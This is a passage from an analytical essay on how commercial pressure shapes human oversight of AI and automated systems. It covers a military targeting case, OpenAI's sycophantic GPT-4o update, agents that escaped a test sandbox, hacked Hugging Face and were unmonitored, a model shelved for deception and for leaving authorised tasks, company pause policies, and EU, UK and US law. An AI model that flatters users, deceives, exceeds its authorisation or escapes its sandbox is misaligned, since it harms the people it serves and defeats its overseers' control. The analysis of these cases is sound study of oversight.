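Operational pressure is probably most extreme in war. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

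A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. That rate is a rough guide to how much reviewing capacity the campaign would have needed. If a proper check took one person two hours, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours of work, or 250 people each working an eight-hour shift. The 86-second average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war.

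Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If the military's records still described the school as a military site, a reviewer might have approved the strike even after an hour of study, unless someone had ordered new images. If somebody did raise a warning, the information was available and the failure was in how others responded. Only the third explanation concerns how people treated the AI's output, and the pace need not have caused that reliance.

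Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). The fact that a human makes the final decision does not show whether oversight was careful or lax.

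The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. The harm and the campaign's rapid pace are well documented, but without the findings, outsiders can't tell who approved the target, when anyone had last checked the intelligence, or whether a slower campaign would have spared the school.

### What can be learned from known failures

A well-documented case can show that something is possible. Robodebt shows that a government can harm hundreds of thousands of people by removing an important human check to save money. But inquiries rarely examine organisations that faced similar pressure and handled it well.

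Cost pressure can be present in most investigated failures even if it doesn't cause them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 organisations that use automated systems are under heavy pressure to cut costs, and that 1% of those 800 and 1% of the rest have a serious failure. Investigators would find heavy pressure in eight of the ten failures. Their reports could all be accurate and still lead a reader to believe that pressure causes failures. To learn that it doesn't, the reader would also need to know how many of the other 990 organisations were under the same pressure.

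The Uber case has the same gap on a smaller scale. Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. Nobody has published how many of those trips had a single operator, or how often operators looked at their phones and nothing happened. Uber might have partly answered the second question if it had reviewed a random sample of the video from its cameras.

Hindsight also makes failures look more predictable than they were. In experiments published by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, people who knew how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who didn't know did. After a death, a manager's warning from the week before looks decisive. To judge how seriously executives should have taken it, we would need to know how many similar warnings they had received and how many of those were not followed by harm.

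Documents written before the harm partly solve this problem, because the people who wrote them didn't know what would happen. They include the Uber manager's email, Cigna's 2014 estimate for the nerve test and the Australian lawyers' advice. They are better evidence of what people knew than later interviews, such as the one in which the former Uber operator said "We saw this coming." But investigators and journalists still choose which documents to quote, and they tend to look for those that explain the disaster.

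Finally, commercial pressure can be present without causing a failure. The NTSB has also found that drivers relied too heavily on automation in crashes of partly automated cars in Florida and California, where no employer had set a testing schedule. People stop watching a machine that usually works, even when nobody is hurrying them. Commercial pressure may therefore explain little about why Vasquez looked away from the road. It better explains why she was alone in the car, but not why her supervisors did not watch the video, which the NTSB attributes to the company's poor safety culture.

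## What the leading AI developers' own records show

Several leading AI developers say that competition limits how cautious they can be. They also publish accounts of their own failures, with details that outsiders could hardly find themselves. The NTSB could demand Uber's records, but readers of these accounts depend mostly on what the companies chose to include.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

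In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making it more likely to give the kinds that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

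Before release, OpenAI's updated model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking with each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet the release process included no test for it. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease alone justified holding the update back. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call.

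OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the sycophancy problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached many of them within days.

OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival in its account. Commercial pressure may still have had an influence through the measurements the company used. Ratings and usage figures measure what customers like, and here OpenAI gave them more weight than a judgement that nobody could quantify. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe much the same problem in workers' pay. However, a charity that relied on user ratings could have made the same mistake.

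Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to give hands-on testing more weight, so that testers who could previously only voice concerns would have a better chance of stopping a release.

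### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains which safeguards were missing.

Such tests help OpenAI find out what a model can do, and so what safeguards it needs before release. The company ran the models without many of the protections in its customers' versions. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

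OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitors it had in early July may have been less capable, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

People at OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

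| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes an internal service. The security team opens an incident, later rebuilds the service, and testing resumes |
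| 11–13 July | The breach of Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and it connects them to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed, although other staff had come across it in May and June. Rasmussen described a similar gap between departments in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. The decision not to stop the test on 27 June looks bad now, but hindsight may exaggerate how clear the danger was, as it may with the manager's warning at Uber.

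It is hard to say how much commercial pressure contributed to this. OpenAI had a technical reason to remove some safeguards, since a test with all of them in place would partly measure the safeguards instead of the model. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts someone. OpenAI doesn't explain in its post why the monitors were off. Running them takes computing power, and the company says it now uses much more of it for monitoring, so it may have been saving money or capacity. Or perhaps nobody thought an isolated test needed monitoring.

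OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved, uses tools in training or testing. It also promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. In June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

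The company also paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work, which it says caused significant costs and delays. These measures did not prevent a recurrence. Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again last weekend*, from 26 September, reports a second pause in training.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Similar failures at three companies could come from the race between them, or from a technical problem that none of them has solved. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, attributes them to the technical problem in remarks quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, though he also wants slower development to give everyone time to solve it.

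### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies are more direct evidence about competition, because a company can use them to say in advance how it would respond to a rival's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models capable of severe harm. OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

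OpenAI reasons that such a release would make the world more dangerous and that its own safeguards would then prevent less of the danger. To avoid a race to the bottom, it set conditions for changing those safeguards. It would have to confirm that the rival had made such a release, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

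The last condition would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal if a rival's were poor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of attempts to misuse a model and a careless rival's block 30%. OpenAI could cut its own to 31% and still have the stronger safeguards. Only the condition about overall risk would then prevent a large cut, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised the same revision because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models that have had extra training for a particular use), and OpenAI had not mentioned this in its list of changes.

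Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop developing more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense when competitors were moving ahead quickly. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

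Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the organisers also cited the February decision.

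Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's position with rough probabilities in a discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping while others continued would then make a good outcome less likely.

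This depends a good deal on what staying in the race does to everyone else. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to only about 67%. If its presence also makes rivals hurry, so that their chance of success falls from 60% to 50%, the total is

1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%

and Anthropic's participation has gained nothing. Other companies can also reason in the same way if they believe that they are the careful ones, in which case none of them stops.

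### Releases and training that companies delayed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, even though competition gives companies a reason to release models as soon as they can. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

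This fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to let such problems block a launch. But the company may also have had commercial reasons. A model that deceives its users is a poor product, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the July breach only weeks before. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision does not seem to have kept it out of the market for long.

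On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

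In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If its nearest rival is three months behind, Anthropic has given up nearly half its lead.

Outside forecasters assessed the delay quite differently. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead from a delay that has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Research can continue with existing models during the delay.

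Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same point to explain the limits of waiting periods. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for its own AI research, and Amodei proposes that AI companies in general wait 60 to 90 days. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by only about four months.

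So Anthropic has committed itself to less than a quarter of the shortest wait it recommends for the industry. One would expect this either from a company that wants to be more careful but fears losing its position, or from one that finds it easier to recommend caution than to practise it.

It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying its training. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished the first stage for other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a share price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious threat to the business. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks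 about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks represented more progress than they once would have.

The shelved model and the delayed training show that these companies can hold back for a while despite competition. Both cases are weaker evidence of what either company would do if caution meant falling a year behind.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

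The letter matters as evidence because many signatories work on the models themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects some of their comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described incentives to go as fast as possible even when there are risks. Both described the pressure in general terms, though, and neither named a test that a company skipped or a warning that it ignored because of a rival.

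The signatories were also a small share of the workforce. Soon after publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Many of the most senior people signed, but we can't infer other employees' views from their signatures.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it, so the employees were not defying their employers. Saying that competition puts pressure on every company does not require them to criticise anyone in particular, so it is weaker evidence than a complaint that managers ignore safety, which could get an employee sacked. The claim may still be true.

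Mowshowitz supports the letter but doubts that competition explains all the neglect of safety. He argues that the companies invest far too little in safety and alignment, and that shifting resources towards them would serve each company's own interests because customers would adopt and buy more. If he is right, some of the shortfall comes from bad judgement, and a company could correct that part without waiting for its rivals. The letter's account applies better to precautions that would make a company lose its position, such as stopping its largest training runs for a year.

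Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' predicament using a standard example from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. Suppose two companies each value a lead over the other at 3, a safe race with no leader at 2, a dangerous race with no leader at 1, and falling behind at 0. Each company prefers to race whether it expects its rival to slow down (3 rather than 2) or to race (1 rather than 0). Both therefore race and end up with 1, when they could have had 2 by slowing down.

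In these terms, Mowshowitz thinks some caution is worthwhile whatever the rival does. The companies' delays in the autumn suggest that this is true at least of short delays. The dilemma may be real for larger sacrifices, and the usual solution is an agreement that each side can verify.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly responded favourably the same day. An agreement between companies to slow down may, however, be illegal.

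Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four firms in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the leaders had agreed to slow progress below the pace competition would produce, which would give paying customers less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers across the country. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer said that private agreements between profit-making companies should not control AI safety.

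The suit is only an allegation, and several executives publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from their companies signing a contract. But the suit could make companies more careful about what they discuss. An agreement to delay releases until models pass certain tests might protect the public, but it might also reduce competition between the companies and the pressure to improve their products, and a court would have to distinguish between these effects.

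Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in the essay he asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to start the work. If Altman is right, antitrust law can't be the main reason that companies have done so little together. A company could also publish its safety tests, or delay its own model as Anthropic did, without any agreement with other companies.

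### How far to trust the companies

Company statements are most believable when they are embarrassing and specific. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it overrode its testers' unease in 2025, or that staff looked at a warning in June 2026 and let the test continue. Outsiders would probably never have learned of either otherwise. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no existing policy on risks from advanced models would have required anyone to tell the public, or even the government, about the breach.

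Outside pressure seems to have improved what OpenAI disclosed. The software developer Simon Willison called its first explanation of the sycophantic update relatively thin but welcomed the second as much more thorough (Willison, 2025). The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's original announcement of the Hugging Face breach was public relations first and an apology second. In July 2026, AI executives demanded more details about the breach, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it, according to Fortune (2026). The company published its full report a month later.

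OpenAI gave outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought, and the researchers published a 91-page analysis. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, and most of the week in which the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems. The independent analysis is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but the account of how the staff responded relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

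General statements about competition deserve more suspicion because they are useful to the companies that make them. They present a company's own choices as an industry problem, and they support rules that would also bind its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell its shares. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Some investors go further and call the proposals regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that the current pace may be worse for everyone else. Investors who want faster development also have an interest in the outcome.

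The leading developers' interest in this claim is a reason to look for other evidence, and there is some. People at companies that trail the leaders also signed the employees' letter, though some of them might expect to lose from rules that kept the companies in their current positions. OpenAI also added a provision about rivals' behaviour to its safety policy more than a year before the current campaign for a slowdown. Evidence that competition caused a particular lapse in checking is harder to find. Alabama's subpoena might produce some, since internal messages could show whether anyone at OpenAI proposed running the monitors during the July tests, and what reason others gave for leaving them off.

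## How laws and courts divide the duty of oversight

The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic loosened or restored in 2025 and 2026 were mostly voluntary. A company can't drop a legal duty just because a rival has moved ahead, though legislators can postpone one. No single law covers all of oversight. In Europe, one set of rules requires developers and deployers to make it possible for people to check AI systems, and another discourages decisions made without real human involvement. Courts decide who pays when something goes wrong.

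### Design and staffing under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, score people's credit or assess claims for public benefits. In insurance, the rules cover only tools for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. A tool for settling food claims like Laura's would therefore probably not be covered, even if Allianz used it in Europe.

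Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer can build in the means to do this, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

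Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The developer must design the tool so that a recruiter can interpret and overrule its rankings, and the supermarket must choose recruiters who know how to do so. If one trained recruiter has an afternoon to check the rankings of 2,000 applicants, it is not clear that anyone has broken the law.

Neither article mentions time or caseload, and they specify the number of reviewers in only one situation. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, asylum or border control where the law treats it as disproportionate.

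A court might still read a time requirement into the Act by deciding that "necessary support" includes enough time, because a recruiter with seven seconds per application can hardly use their competence or authority. The developer could also state in its instructions that each application needs four minutes, and the supermarket would then have to follow them. But a developer has little reason to write that if a rival claims its tool needs less checking. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the developer's measures, and a deployer would surely cite that to defend its staffing.

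The Act deals fairly plainly with a reviewer's information, skill and authority. Whether it covers the reviewer's time is arguable, and neither article protects a reviewer who disagrees with the system more often than managers would like.

The AI Act asks developers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context, which also cause the bias. Wrong suggestions from ChatGPT misled even physicians with training in AI, so awareness alone probably doesn't help much.

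Breaches will also be hard to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily be applied to a requirement like effective oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart names the reviewers, but it doesn't show how many cases they handle or errors they catch. Testing reviewers with planted errors would provide better evidence, but Article 26 doesn't require it.

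Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision, so a company can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer.

*EU AI Act Enforcement*, a summary by the compliance vendor Sorena, puts the maximum fine for breaching duties of this kind at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Small firms face the lower of the two.

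### Postponed duties and exempt systems

Nobody has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. They were due to apply to hiring tools and similar systems from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators said that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the original date could raise costs significantly.

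Some systems will be exempt for much longer. The rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. If the supermarket's hiring tool goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, its developer can keep selling it and the supermarket can keep using it without either having any duty under these articles.

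Since developers update AI products often, many older systems should come under the rules eventually. But the exemption gives developers a reason to put off major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The same amendment weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The legislators thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some companies and a burden on small ones in particular. A company that gives its reviewers a short online course would probably comply, regardless of how much they learned.

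### Powers over the most advanced models

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. The Commission can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce its risks, or have the model withdrawn. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

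So far the European Commission has preferred to hold technical discussions with developers, which it describes as its "first tool of choice", and it keeps its formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough. These discussions may well get problems fixed faster than a legal fight would, but outsiders can't see what a developer admitted or promised.

The summer's hacking incidents could be the first test of the formal powers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about how their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

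What the Commission can do depends largely on an exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such research. If it doesn't, the Commission could act on a model that customers use but not on the tests in which OpenAI had left its monitors off. Timing may also matter, because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, when the duty to reduce systemic risks had applied for almost a year but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

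The 2026 amendment also divides supervision. When a developer sells a system built on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the developer, while national authorities supervise outside companies that use the system. If the supermarket's hiring tool came from such a developer, the AI Office would examine whether recruiters could overrule it, and a national authority would examine whether they had the training and support to do so.

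### Decisions that nobody really makes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. It applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A company then needs the person's explicit consent, a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, or specific legal authority. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must also let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

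Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside it. A company might therefore add one mainly for that purpose. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a reviewer makes no difference to a system's classification. European data protection authorities have long said that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. To enforce this, they have to find out what the reviewer did.

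The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made evasion harder in December 2023 with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the lending decisions, but the lenders did not know how the scores worked.

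The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The CJEU reasoned, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that if only the bank's act counted as a decision, people in OQ's position would face a gap in legal protection. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

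Under the ruling, a high rate of agreement between lenders' decisions and the score is evidence that the score comes under Article 22. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that such a rate can't show whether reviewers are careless, but the court asked only how heavily lenders relied on the score, not whether they had good reasons to. A very accurate score is therefore more likely to come under Article 22 than a poor one. The maker's legal position also depends on how lenders use the score, which the maker may not be able to see.

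The court gave no percentage for "strongly". The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment rejected about 15% of recommendations from a tool that was almost always right, and it is unclear whether they would meet that standard.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

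However, the consequences of failing the test are now milder. Since February 2026, UK companies can generally make significant decisions with no real human involvement, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and have a person look at it. So the UK now defines nominal review more clearly but often lets a company skip review until somebody complains. That could work for refused loans, which applicants will notice, but less well for job adverts that people don't know the system never showed them.

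California's SB 1120 is stricter but applies only to health insurers. Since January 2025, a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional has had to decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers "other software tools" as well as AI and algorithms, so a claims system like Cigna's could be covered even if, as Cigna argues, it is not an algorithm.

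SB 1120 comes closer than the AI Act to describing the work of review, because it requires a doctor to consider the patient's history, which can't be done without opening the file. But the same part of California's code gives insurers five business days to decide an ordinary request for treatment and 72 hours for an urgent one, and it sets no minimum time for reading. An insurer with too few doctors would find it easier to prove that it met the deadline than that it considered each patient. SB 1120 also doesn't cover many patients, because federal law governs Medicare plans and most of the plans that large employers fund themselves.

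### Payment after harm

In the economic models, a firm's care depended on its liability share, and compensation law is one of the main things that determine that share. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

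The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a developer that made its software too hard to oversee may face that presumption.

Suppose diagnostic software misses a tumour and an overworked radiologist misses it too. If a court finds the software defective, the patient can claim full compensation from its developer, and the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce the amount. The developer may be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. This gives developers a financial reason to care how their customers check the product.

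However, the directive doesn't make the hospital liable for poor checking. It also covers only death, injury, property damage and lost data, so it wouldn't help a rejected job applicant or a policyholder like Laura whose insurer wrongly refused to pay.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover harm caused by somebody's fault. If a claimant showed that a deployer had failed to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions required, a court could have presumed that this failure led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants must therefore rely on national negligence law and, in most cases, prove that better checking would have caught the error. That is often nearly impossible without records of how long the reviewer spent and what was on the screen.

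Responsibility can be easier to assign when a company uses no reviewer. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few companies have tried the separate-entity argument since.

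Responsibility is much less clear when one company supplies the tool and another makes the decision. In *Mobley v Workday*, job applicants in the United States allege that Workday's hiring software discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a June 2026 ruling that claims under California law could continue because Workday has its headquarters there.

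According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday's latest filings, from 10 November 2026, asked the judge not to let applicants sue as nationwide groups and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. The company describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

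SCHUFA made much the same argument and lost, but only after a court had accepted that lenders nearly always followed poor scores. Nobody has established how often recruiters follow Workday's scores. Workday says that for most of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

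This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications fail anyway. If 95% fail without the tool and 98% fail with it, nearly everyone in both groups reports a rejection, even though the tool has cut an applicant's chance of success from 5% to 2%. But the applicants have to prove that the tool had an effect like this, and their own expert gave no opinion on causation. Article 26 of the AI Act would help future applicants in Europe a little, because it requires employers who use such a system to tell them.

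In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court looked beyond the individuals who had failed to check. It considered two cases in which lawyers had cited non-existent authorities in court. In one, a housing dispute, a barrister had cited five invented cases, though she denied using AI improperly. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

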